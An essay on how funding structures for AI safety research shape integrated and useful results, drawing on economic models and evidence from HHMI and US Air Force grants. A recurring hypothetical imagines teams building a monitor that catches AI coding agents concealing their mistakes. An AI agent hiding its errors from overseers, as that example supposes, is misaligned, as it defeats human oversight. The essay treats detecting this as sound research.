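# How Funding Structure Shapes the Output of AI Safety Research

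## Ways of funding research, and what an integrated result is

A funding structure is the set of terms on which somebody pays for research. Governments, charities and companies use many different structures, from a small grant for one professor's project to long-term support for a whole institute. Economists, sociologists and program evaluators have studied for decades which terms lead to results that fit together and that other people use. Most of their evidence comes from biomedicine, energy, defence and semiconductors. They have far less evidence from AI safety research, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Within that field, alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Other parts of the field include testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and building safeguards that work even when a model misbehaves.

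Two awards from 2026 show how much funding terms can differ. Early in the year the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, announced sixty grants, each for a separate project, from the Alignment Project, a £27m fund that governments, companies and charities pay into. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, Stanford researchers who want to make model training more predictable, and the non-profit LawZero, whose planned AI system would reason in ways that people can inspect.

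A few months later, people from the team that ran the fund helped to found Resolution, a non-profit that wants to bring a similar spread of subjects into one organisation of 40 to 80 people. Its main reason is that ideas would travel faster. Resolution argues that if separate organisations share ideas only every six months, and AI far more capable than people arrives within a few years, the field gets very few rounds of exchange. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is funding Resolution with a grant of $160 million (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*), which is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project at 2026 exchange rates. Neither the Alignment Project nor Resolution has run long enough for anyone to compare their results.

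### Five choices

A funding structure consists of five choices: who sets the research question, who selects what gets funded, what unit gets the money, how long the funding lasts, and who can stop or redirect the work. Apart from money, the sixty grants and the institute differ in these five choices.

UK AISI set two broad challenges for its grants in *Our priority research areas*: how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop systems that do. Applicants proposed projects within those limits, and expert reviewers and a board chose among them. At Resolution, a handful of research directors will set the direction and hire staff in their own areas. UK AISI funds individual projects, with grants of between £50,000 and £1m according to its *The Alignment Project*, while Coefficient Giving funds Resolution as an entire organisation. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution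 $108m as a base and made a further $52m conditional on hiring and computing needs, so it kept some ability to withhold about a third of the money.

Research funders use a fairly small number of arrangements. The most familiar is the individual grant, which funds one investigator or small team to carry out a project they proposed. A centre grant gives several years of funding to a group of investigators who share a theme, leadership and facilities. Centres usually contain several teams, and the National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) warns that those teams' goals may not align. In a research consortium, several independent organisations receive or pool money for a joint program. The AI Safety Fund is a partial example, because AI developers and philanthropies pooled over $10m but each grantee has a separate project. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement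 of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one group of grantees was chosen from over 100 proposals.

Under the program-manager model, one person with a fixed term, also called a program director, designs a program, picks the projects and can change or end them. Changing a running project's milestones or budget, or ending it early, is known as active management, and an individual grant has no one in a position to do this. A current example in AI safety is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m program on mathematical guarantees for AI systems at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). AI models improved faster than the program's designers had expected, and Ammann, in the *Safeguarded AI* program thesis of May 2026, reports moving £18m from training specialised models to software tools.

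Core funding pays for an organisation's general work rather than a named project. Resolution has a single funder so far. FAR.AI, another AI safety research non-profit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had money from several funders. This presumably makes it harder for any one of them to steer the organisation.

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit with full-time staff, set up to build one tool, dataset or method. *About FROs*, by Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches many of them, gives the usual scale as $20m to $50m, three to seven years and a team of 10 to 30 or more, with measurable milestones fixed in advance. The FRO closest to AI safety is the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs and the correctness of software. Its field was changing too quickly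 for yearly roadmaps, so it switched to six-month ones for the period from September 2026.

The remaining types of funding are fellowships, prizes and company teams. A fellowship pays a person, often early in a career, and may supply a mentor; FAR.AI planned one for twenty or more fellows a year. A prize pays for work after it is done. The $10,000 Norm Hardy Prize, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Secure AI*, rewards work that makes secure computing easy to use, so it is only marginally related to AI safety. Company teams need no outside funder, since firms such as OpenAI pay their own alignment staff. OpenAI has also given $7.5m to the Alignment Project, arguing in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe.

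The table sets out the typical terms. Individual funders depart from them.

| Structure | Who sets the question | Who selects | What unit gets the money | For how long | Who can stop or redirect | AI safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual grant | The applicant, within the funder's theme | Reviewers | One project | Usually 1 to 5 years | The investigator; the funder seldom steps in | Alignment Project |
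| Centre grant | A group of applicants | Reviewers | Several teams with shared leadership and facilities | Often 5 years or more | The centre's director; the funder at renewal | No clear current case |
| Research consortium | The members jointly | The members or their board | A joint program | While members keep paying | The members, by agreement or by leaving | AI Safety Fund (pooled money only) |
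| Program-manager model | The program manager | The program manager | A set of linked projects | A fixed term, often 3 to 5 years | The program manager, at any time | Safeguarded AI |
| Core-funded institute | The institute's leaders | The funder picks the institute; its leaders pick staff | An organisation | Several years or open-ended | The leaders; the funder at renewal | Resolution |
| Focused research organisation | The founders, before launch | The funder or parent body | A full-time team with one thing to build | 3 to 7 years | The leaders and parent body, against milestones | Lean FRO (nearest case) |
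| Fellowship | The fellow, often with a mentor | The host program | One person | Months to a few years | The fellow and mentor | FAR.AI's fellowships |
| Prize | The prize-giver names a field or goal | Judges, afterwards | A finished piece of work | No term | Only the researchers | Norm Hardy Prize |
| Company team | The company's leaders | Its managers | A department | While the company pays | The company's leaders, at any time | OpenAI's alignment staff |

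Many awards fit two rows of the table. The Alignment Project resembles a consortium to its funders but sixty individual grants to its researchers. UK AISI staff also helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and can give a project an expert to consult while it runs, which is a limited form of program management. Resolution also has a small budget for making grants to others.

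### Integrated results and useful results

An integrated result combines the work of several contributors and could not be had by placing their separate outputs side by side. Resolution's founders give an example from debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, so that a person can supervise systems that know more than the person does. Researchers can use game theory to work out which strategies the debaters would settle on and whether those strategies are safe, but they need learning theory to determine whether practical training will ever get the debaters there. One paper on each subject would leave the problem unsolved, because the safe strategy might be one that training never reaches. An integrated result would be a form of debate in which training produces the safe outcome.

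A useful result is an output that someone outside the team that produced it uses to make a decision, build a system or do further research. A result can be integrated or useful without being both. For example, a safety test that one programmer writes alone is useful but not integrated if five companies run it before each release. If four universities spend three years on a joint framework that nobody else uses, the result is integrated but not useful.

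Integration also requires people to spend time and money making their separate work fit together, such as by holding meetings, agreeing on shared formats, and rewriting one part when another changes. This coordination cost doesn't directly produce research, so a funder should want integration only where the problem needs it.

### Three kinds of team

Researchers who study collaborative projects distinguish co-acting, coordinated and integrated teams. To see the difference, suppose a funder wants a monitor that catches AI coding agents when they hide their mistakes, and pays three groups: testers who create situations that tempt an agent to hide a mistake, interpretability researchers who look for signs of concealment inside the model, and engineers who build the monitoring software.

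In a co-acting team the groups share a grant and a title. The testers publish a set of test situations, the interpretability researchers publish a study of whichever model they already know well, and the engineers build a monitor that reads only the agent's written output. They meet once a year, and the final report has three chapters. Three separate grants would have produced much the same output.

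A coordinated team agrees on who delivers what, and when. All three groups use the same model. The testers hand over a thousand labelled examples by month six, the interpretability researchers use these to train a detector by month twelve, and the engineers then install the detector in their software. The parts connect, but each group still chooses its own methods, and the groups are slow to learn of problems in each other's work. If the detector is too slow to run on every action, the engineers don't find out until month thirteen.

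In an integrated team, the groups work on the monitor together from the start and change their plans in response to one another's findings. In the second month, the engineers say how fast the detector has to be, so the interpretability researchers replace their most accurate method with a faster one. The faster method confuses concealment with ordinary uncertainty, so the testers write new situations to separate the two. The team ends up with a monitor that has a known rate of missed cases and that no group could have specified at the beginning.

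The three kinds of team can be told apart by what happens when the interpretability group fails. The co-acting team loses a chapter, the coordinated team has a gap in its schedule, and the integrated team has to redesign the monitor. The National Research Council calls this task interdependence, and more of it also creates more occasions for conflict. None of the three is best in general. While nobody knows which approach to alignment works, a funder may want sixty unrelated ideas, and co-acting is then the cheap and sensible choice. The funding structure doesn't determine which kind of team results, since a centre grant can easily pay for a co-acting team that shares a building.

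### Why papers, citations and patents are weak measures

Most research on science teams uses data from existing databases. *The Science of Team Science* (Hall, Vogel and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 109 quantitative studies and found that 62% used publication data, for instance to measure productivity or scientific impact. Such data are cheap, go back decades and allow comparisons across thousands of awards, more than interviews could cover.

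They are poor at detecting integration, though. A paper with nine authors looks the same in a database whether the nine worked everything out together or combined three separately written sections. In the invented project, the co-acting team would probably publish three papers within two years, and the integrated team would publish one, later. Counting papers would rank the two teams in the wrong order if the aim was a working monitor.

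Use is also hard to measure. A citation shows that another author mentioned a paper, perhaps in a list of background reading or to disagree with it. An engineer who builds the monitor into a product has no reason to cite anything. Patents record a legal claim to an invention, whether or not anyone makes it, and they miss tools that researchers give away. Many AI safety researchers also publish in blog posts and online forums, which citation databases cover badly. So if a study finds that a funding structure raised citations, it shows that the work got more attention from other scientists, which may or may not mean that more people used it.

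Some funders have begun to ask for other outputs. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) wants teams in its X-Labs initiative to go beyond publications and datasets and develop technology until private investors will take it on. It has backed the initiative with $1.5 billion over ten years. Founders of the FRO model ask each organisation to plan from the start for who will take over its tools afterwards. This could be a permanent foundation, a state-supported body or a company (Marblestone, 2025). Whether one of these takes over a tool is a more direct sign of use than a citation count, but it takes years to observe and is hard to compare across fields.

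### Why comparisons are hard

Even with perfect measures of output, a simple comparison of funding structures would be misleading because of selection bias, since funders choose whom they fund. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Team capability was one of the criteria for the first cut. If the funded teams go on to do better work than the other applicants, some of the gap will come from the money and some from UK AISI's choice of capable teams, and the two effects cannot be separated using the raw numbers.

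Large awards make this problem worse because they tend to go to groups that were already strong. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the Resolution award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's founders include UK AISI's chief scientist. If Resolution outperforms the sixty grants by 2030, the cause might be its single-institute structure, its larger budget, or its people, who might have done just as well on separate grants.

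Breakthroughs are also rare, so the results of a single program, even a famous one, are weak evidence about its funding structure. Suppose one alignment project in a hundred leads to a breakthrough. A program of sixty independent projects would then have about a 55% chance (0.99^60) of producing none. If a better funding structure doubled the rate to two in a hundred, a program of sixty would still produce none about 30% of the time. If the two programs were run side by side many times, the better one would produce more breakthroughs in only about half of the trials, and the rest would be ties or wins for the worse structure. Funders also do not always repeat their programs. UK AISI first promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026 and later said that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year.

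The cleanest test would be to assign funding structures to researchers by lottery, but funders seldom agree to this. Most of the stronger evidence comes from quasi-experiments, which compare funded and unfunded groups, or differently funded groups, that were not randomly assigned but can be made comparable. For example, an evaluator might compare proposals that narrowly won a grant with proposals that narrowly lost, since the two sets should differ in little except the money. This works for a program with hundreds of similar applications and a ranked list, but not for an institute that is the only one of its kind.

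## Theory: how grant terms change what researchers do

Clean comparisons of funding structures are scarce, but four economic models give reasons to expect one structure to do better than another. The models were mostly developed with company managers, factory workers and drug developers in mind. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) wrote in *Designing Scientific Grants* that they knew of no formal analysis comparing grants with other ways of paying for research, so applying the models to grants takes some interpretation.

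### Tolerating early failure

Researchers often choose between a method that works fairly well and an untried one that might be much better. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) modelled this choice over two periods, each ending in success or failure. The conventional method has a known chance of success. The new method's chance is unknown and looks lower at first, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional method. The researcher can also shirk, which fails most often. Exploring means trying the new method first, keeping it after a success and going back to the conventional method after a failure. The funder (an employer or investor in most of Manso's examples) sees each result but not which method the researcher used.

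In Manso's illustrative numbers, the conventional method succeeds half the time, while the new one has a 30% chance at first and a 70% chance after a success. A researcher who uses the conventional method twice can expect one success. A researcher who explores, trying the new method first and keeping it only if it succeeds, can expect 0.3 successes in the first period and 0.56 in the second (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.86 in total. Exploring loses 0.2 expected successes in the first period but gains 0.06 in every later one, so it produces more successes overall if the work goes on for at least five periods. It also does so within two periods if four researchers can all use what one of them learned. A funder with many grantees may therefore want more exploration than any one of them would choose alone.

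If the funder wants exploration, paying for early success is a mistake, because the conventional method is more likely to produce it. Manso shows that the cheapest contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for success in the first period and rewards success in the second, so a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The contract may even pay for an early failure. With the numbers above, explorers fail in the first period 70% of the time, compared with 50% for conventional researchers. Explorers are also slightly less likely to succeed twice in a row (21% against 25%). An early failure is therefore better evidence of exploration than two successes. But shirkers fail 75% of the time, so the contract still needs to reward later success.

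The funder has to commit to these terms at the start. If it offers a new contract each period, rewarding first-period success pushes the researcher back to the conventional method, and rewarding first-period failure encourages shirking. With Manso's numbers, short contracts can get the researcher to explore only if the new method takes less than about 28% as much effort as the conventional one. Researchers also need prompt feedback, since they can't abandon a failed method until they know it has failed.

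*Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) applies similar reasoning to grants. Most US life-science laboratories depend on National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, which come up for renewal every three to five years. Azoulay and Li argue that if a funder bases renewal on publication counts, scientists may publish a paper from a weak project instead of dropping it, and may avoid risky projects. A study of investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which is more lenient at the first renewal, tests Manso's prediction.

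In the model, the threat of losing funding discourages shirking, but it also makes the conventional method more attractive because that method is less likely to fail early. This complicates the case for staged funding, in which a funder pays a little at first and more if the work shows promise. Carnehl and colleagues favour staged grants for encouraging productive use of the money, and Azoulay and Li point out that such grants let a funder take risks on early ideas without losing much.

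Stopping the failed project but continuing to pay the researcher would give some of both benefits. Explorers in Manso's model drop the new method after a failure anyway, so ending the project does no harm by itself. A program manager with other work to offer can keep paying the researcher, but a funder that pays for one project at a time usually can't.

Researchers also have to believe that the funder will tolerate failure. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank gave the team a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its tests failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team was trying to sell itself to the rest of the bank, which wouldn't accept it if it failed too often. Researchers who will need another grant in three years are in a similar position, even if their current funder promises to tolerate failure.

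### Rewarding what a funder can count

Most researchers have several tasks, and funders can measure some of them far better than others. They can easily count papers, but it's much harder to tell how well someone repeated another group's experiment, maintained a dataset or rewrote code so that a colleague could use it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who divide their attention between tasks like these. In the main version of the model, workers can move effort freely between tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. Workers in the model also enjoy work up to a point, so on a fixed salary they still do a fair amount and are willing to divide it as the employer asks.

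A reward for the measured task therefore also draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Suppose an extra hour on papers is worth 10 to the funder, an extra hour on integration is worth 8, and each extra hour on papers takes half an hour away from integration. The funder gains 10 and loses 4, so it should base the reward on the net gain of 6. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation this is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values of extra effort on each task and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on papers displaces effort on integration. The best reward is smaller still if papers are a noisy measure of effort and the researcher dislikes risk. But the funder should reward papers more if the two tasks help each other, for example if writing a paper about a dataset makes it easier to document the dataset for other users.

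Their most striking result is that if a job is worthless without a task that can't be measured, the best reward for the measured task is zero. Any positive reward would lead the worker to put all their effort into the measured task, leaving the job worthless. This holds even for workers who don't mind risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against rewarding individual projects when people also do team work and nobody can easily assess each person's contribution to it. Integrated results fit this description fairly well, because they have no value until somebody makes the parts work together, and outsiders can seldom tell who did so.

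Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from business. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchise holders keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no performance pay. Their explanation is that franchise holders own the restaurant's future value, so strong rewards for current sales don't lead them to neglect it. These patterns fit the theory but are weak evidence about scientists.

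Besides offering flat pay, an employer can limit the activities that compete for a worker's time, or split up the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should belong to one person, and that tasks that are easy to measure should go to one person and tasks that are hard to measure to another. For example, a research centre could judge its scientists on their papers and pay an engineer a salary to maintain shared software. Integration is harder to assign to someone else. In the earlier example of a monitor for AI coding agents, a separate "integrator" couldn't have made the detector faster, so the interpretability researchers had to do it themselves.

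This model is hard to apply to grants mainly because funders control only some of a researcher's rewards. A funder can ignore publication counts, but universities will still use them for promotion, and scientists still want to publish first. Carnehl and colleagues cite evidence from structural biology that scientists complete projects faster, and at lower quality, when the projects offer more recognition. An institute with full-time staff can probably reduce the influence of these outside rewards more than a grant to a professor can, although staff who hope to return to a university will still want papers.

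### Freedom and direction

A funder can also tell researchers what to work on, rather than adjusting their rewards. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares universities, where scientists choose their own approach, with firms, where the owner chooses. In its model, an idea passes through a fixed number of stages and leads to a valuable product only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the idea forward, or an alternative, which doesn't. Nobody knows which approach a scientist will prefer until the scientist has studied the idea. Firms can insist on the practical approach, but must pay higher wages because scientists dislike giving up the choice.

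Let p be the chance that the practical approach succeeds, α the chance that the scientist would choose it freely, V the value of completing the current stage, and z the extra pay that would make up for working on the less appealing approach. Directing the scientist to take the practical approach raises the chance of success from αp to p, which is worth (1 − α)pV. It also raises the wage by (1 − α)z, because scientists mind being overruled only when they would have chosen differently. Direction is therefore worthwhile when pV is greater than z. How often scientists would choose differently affects the size of the gain or loss from direction, but not which arrangement is better.

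V, the value of succeeding at a stage, rises as the idea gets closer to a finished product, so the best order is freedom first and direction later. Aghion and colleagues prove that this holds even if some stages are much harder than others. In their example, a drug takes ten stages to develop and would be worth $10 billion. At the last stage, wages hardly matter compared with having every scientist on the task. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will all succeed, so a success is worth about $10 million, and the difference between paying a scientist $100,000 and $200,000 a year matters much more.

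Directing research too early can also reduce the number of people working on it. In another of their examples, a project has eight stages, and the best plan is to leave the first three to universities, which gives a 7.8% chance of success. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, partly because the firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming that university scientists cost nothing.

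Scientists who take the alternative approach instead of the practical one may also start new lines of research. When Aghion and colleagues include this possibility in their model, freedom remains the better choice for longer. Firms in this version ignore the new lines because they are too far from a product to be profitable at a firm's wages. Azoulay and Li cite a study that supports the general idea. It found that open access to genetically engineered mice brought in new researchers and led to more diverse research paths.

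How much scientists value freedom is uncertain. Aghion and colleagues rely on a study of biology PhDs with several job offers, which suggests a wage gap of roughly 20–30%. They argue that this understates the extra pay needed to get scientists to accept direction, since some would never consider a directed job. For a program manager, directing the research might mean that good researchers don't apply.

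An employer can also direct only part of a researcher's time. 3M and Google, for example, have let some employees spend a day a week on their own ideas. But a firm, or a manager who can redirect a project at any time, can't credibly promise to leave scientists alone while keeping the right to overrule them. Funders also need a rough idea of how many stages remain before they can apply the rule. Drug developers can usually estimate this, but alignment researchers have much less information to base an estimate on.

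### Results that need every part

Aghion and colleagues' stages come one after another, but many results need several parts that different people can work on at the same time, and are worthless if any part is missing. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. It is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

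Kremer's model predicts that highly skilled workers will work with one another. Suppose a product needs four parts and each has a 60% chance of working, so that all four work 13% of the time. Raising one part's chance to 90% adds about 6 percentage points. If the other three parts were already at 90%, the same improvement would add about 22 points. A strong team is therefore worth more alongside other strong teams than on a problem where the other parts are likely to fail.

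Complementary parts also affect how a funder should distribute its projects. Suppose a usable monitor for AI coding agents needs four components: realistic test situations, a detector, software that runs the detector on every action, and a procedure for handling alarms. Each project works on one component and has a 60% chance of success. One success per component is enough, and the funder has money for eight projects.

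If the funder picks the eight best proposals without regard to component, the projects might fall across the components at random. Each project then has a 15% chance (0.25 × 0.6) of supplying any particular component. The chance of getting all four is

1 − 4(0.85)⁸ + 6(0.70)⁸ − 4(0.55)⁸ + (0.40)⁸ = 0.223,

or about 22%. The formula subtracts the chance that each component is missing, then corrects for cases in which two or more are missing at once. Much of the trouble comes from gaps: 38% of the time, at least one component gets no project at all.

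If a manager assigns two projects to each component, a component is missing only if both its projects fail, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). The chance of getting all four components is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. Both arrangements produce 4.8 successful projects on average, so a funder who counted only successful projects would see no difference between them.

The manager can do better by funding one project per component, waiting for the results, and then spreading the other four projects over the components that failed.

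| Components missing after round one | Chance | Where the other four projects go | Chance of completing the set | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1296 | Not needed | 1 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 0.3456 | Four on the missing one | 0.9744 | 0.337 |
| 2 | 0.3456 | Two on each | 0.7056 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.1536 | Two on one, one on each of the others | 0.3024 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.0256 | One on each | 0.1296 | 0.003 |
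| Total | 1 | | | 0.760 |

This plan produces all eight components about 76% of the time. Management has such a large effect only because the monitor needs all of them. If the eight projects were rival approaches and the funder needed only one to work, at least one would work 99.9% of the time under all three plans.

### When the manager is wrong

The example so far assumes that the manager knows which four components the monitor needs. Suppose instead that there is a chance q that the manager has named the wrong ones, in which case the managed plans produce nothing and the scattered grants are unaffected. The plan with two projects per component then succeeds with probability 0.498(1 − q), which falls below the scattered grants' 0.223 once q passes about 55%. The two-round plan succeeds with probability 0.760(1 − q), which falls below 0.223 once q passes about 71%.

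These margins are smaller than they look, because the manager has to be right about all four components. A manager who is right about each one 80% of the time, independently, identifies all four correctly only 41% of the time. The chance of error is then 59%, so scattered grants beat the plan that funds two projects per component, but not the two-round plan. However, the test favors scattered grants, because applicants often share a manager's mistaken beliefs and may all propose work on the same fashionable component.

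The example also assumes that a second project on a component has a 60% chance of success even if the first failed. Some components may be impossible with current knowledge, in which case a second attempt would fail for the same reason as the first. If every failure had this cause, both managed plans would succeed 13% of the time and scattered grants 8%, and most of the benefit of redirecting money would disappear.

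The two-round plan also takes twice as long. After one round it has a 13% chance of a full set, compared with 50% for the plan that funds all eight projects at once, and a funder who needs the monitor before a fixed date may have time for only one round. The two-round plan further requires the manager to tell at the end of the first round which projects have failed, which is often unclear in research.

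Management also costs money. If it uses up the budget for one project, the chance of success falls from 50% to 36% when all the projects run at once, and from 76% to 66% when they run in two rounds. If it uses up the budget for three projects, the one-round plan does worse than scattered grants, at 18%.

Finally, the example assumes that four successful components will fit together without further work, and that an incomplete set has no value. In practice, joining the components takes coordination, which is likely to be harder when the teams chose their methods separately. An incomplete set can also have value, since a good detector might help researchers study a different kind of misbehaviour even if nobody finishes the monitor. Scattered grants may produce more of these unplanned benefits.

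## Natural experiments on grant terms

Manso predicted that tolerating early failure encourages exploration. The best-known test of this prediction comes from American biomedicine, where two funders have paid similar scientists on very different terms.

### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, appoints scientists as "investigators", usually for five years, and they keep their university posts. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared these investigators with scientists who relied on the NIH's standard grant, which pays for a particular project and ends abruptly if it isn't renewed. HHMI chooses people rather than projects, so its investigators can drop a failing line of work. At renewal, they submit only their five best papers, although the average investigator publishes 29 in the first five years.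 Those who aren't renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

NIH grantees can take risks too. In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in Mario Capecchi's application but advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it led to a Nobel Prize in 2007. But he later wrote that his funding would have ended if the results had not come in time.

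Azoulay and colleagues first checked that HHMI is as lenient as its reputation suggests. HHMI ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's publications during the term predicted renewal at the second review but not at the first, which is close to the optimal contract in Manso's model.

The study compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Ordinary NIH grantees would have made a poor comparison group because HHMI picks people who have already done outstanding work. The prize winners worked in the same fields, and similar juries had chosen them. But their prizes were small and paid out only once, so they still needed NIH grants.

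Azoulay and colleagues then estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from what HHMI looks for, above all highly cited papers from the scientist's own laboratory. They dropped four investigators who were too accomplished to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance, and weighted the remaining prize winners by how much they resembled investigators. If p is the estimated chance of appointment, the weight is p/(1 − p), so a prize winner with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. For their preferred estimate, they also compared changes in each person's output rather than levels, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

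By that estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the top 5% for citations by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The last figure depends heavily on the method. Comparing changes without the weights gives 44%, and a comparison that ignores selection gives 162%. The investigators' work also moved into new areas. The keywords of their papers overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier work than the prize winners' did, and a wider range of journals cited the investigators' papers.

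For three years after appointment, the two groups published at about the same rate. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder that evaluated the program at the end of a three-year grant would have found no benefit.

### Is the Hughes effect selection or money?

The difference may arise because HHMI's juries are good at spotting scientists who are about to do great work. Azoulay and colleagues reply that, before appointment, investigators and the comparison scientists worked on similarly novel topics and, after weighting, had similar output trends. Universities also choose the nominees and have few places to fill, so adventurous scientists can't put themselves forward. The most interesting evidence is that investigators produced about a third more "flops", meaning papers that did worse on citations than everything the scientist had published before appointment.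 If selection were the whole explanation, there would be little reason to expect more flops.

The increase in flops is weaker evidence against selection than it looks, because people who publish more papers will have more flops. One of the weighted comparisons shows 26% more papers and 31% more flops, so flops per paper hardly rose. The same comparison shows 94% more papers in the top 1%, which is far more than the extra output can explain. The evidence for more big successes is therefore better than the evidence for more flops. Azoulay and colleagues accept that they can't rule out the possibility that the jury was good at picking scientists who were about to do something new.

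The harder objection is that HHMI's generous research budgets, rather than its grant terms, may explain the results. Its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues answer that if good ideas are scarce, extra money won't produce proportionally more of them, so output per dollar understates what the terms achieved. They add, correctly, that the shift to new topics doesn't depend on how much anyone published, but a richer laboratory can also better afford the equipment and staff that a new topic needs. The study gives decent evidence that HHMI's whole package changed what scientists did, but much less evidence that a funder could get the same change by altering the terms and leaving the budget alone.

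Prestige seems to matter less, since appointment only modestly raised citations to papers the investigators had already published. Recruiting talented students may matter more, because the average investigator trained 1.1 future winners of the early-career prizes, against 0.2 for the comparison group. This suggests that such students sought out HHMI laboratories.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

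A regression discontinuity, the formal version of comparing narrow winners with narrow losers, deals with selection more convincingly. It requires a funder that scores applicants and funds everyone above a cutoff. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't use it because HHMI's juries gave letter grades rather than continuous scores, and the cutoff moved with the quality of the candidates.

Suppose a funder ranks 200 proposals and pays for the top 100. Without a grant, the chance that a proposal leads to a tool somebody uses falls steadily with rank, from 40% at the top to 10% at the bottom. A grant raises every proposal's chance by 10 percentage points. On average, 42% of the winners and 17% of the losers produce such a tool, so comparing the two groups would overstate the effect of a grant as 25 points. The other 15 points come from the winners having better proposals.

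If an evaluator compares only the proposals ranked 91 to 100 with those ranked 101 to 110, the success rates are 35.7% and 24.2%. The gap is 11.5 points, close to the real effect of 10. The evaluator can remove the remaining 1.5-point error by fitting one line through the winners' results and another through the losers', then measuring the jump between the lines at the cutoff.

The method fails if someone can move a favoured applicant above the funding line, so evaluators check whether applicants bunch just above it. Evaluators also have to pool many competitions, because with ten proposals on each side of the line, chance alone would typically move the gap between the two groups by about 20 points. The result strictly applies only to applicants near the line, who may gain more or less from a grant than the strongest applicants do.

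### Open and specified topics at the US Air Force

The US Air Force has run the competitions that this method needs. It buys early-stage research from small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. In its usual competitions, it describes in detail the product it wants, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two types of competition.

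Both kinds of competition used the same review process, in which three evaluators scored each proposal independently and the budget determined the cutoff. Scores did not bunch above the cutoff, and the evaluators disagreed so often that one of them would have struggled to control who won. The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an SBIR award before. The table shows, in percentage points, how much winning changed a firm's chances of each outcome by January 2023.

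| Outcome after the award decision | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning a specified-topic award | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| Two or more further SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

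None of the effects in the specified-topic column is statistically significant at the 5% level. The closest to a benefit is a higher estimated chance of winning more SBIR awards, which the military considers a problem because some firms live off these awards and never supply a working product. The difference between open and specified awards is statistically significant for the first four outcomes.

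The contracts are the most informative outcome for judging whether the research produced useful results. The military can put SBIR-funded technology into service only through a contract outside the program, so such a contract is much closer to real use than a citation. It's still an imperfect measure, because Howell and colleagues could follow only firms, and a firm's later contract may be for work the award didn't fund.

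The estimates are also rough. The 20-point difference in the chance of a contract between open and specified awards has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 39 points. Across all 21,365 proposals since 2003, the difference is 9 points, with an interval of about 1 to 18.

The cutoff shows the effect of winning within each kind of competition, but not whether openness explains the difference between them, since firms chose which kind to enter. Applicants to open competitions tended to be smaller, and 9.7% had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3% of applicants to specified ones. Howell and colleagues tested the role of openness in three ways. Adjusting for firms' age, size and technology hardly changed the results. Among the specified topics, winning in the third with the most varied proposals raised a firm's chance of a patent by about 7 percentage points more than winning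 in a narrower topic. Among 507 firms that had applied to specified competitions before entering an open one, an open award raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points.

Openness itself therefore seems to matter for contracts and patents. The evidence is weaker for venture capital, where the second test showed no clear difference and the effect in the third was no longer significant after adjustments. Investors may care more about what kind of firm is applying.

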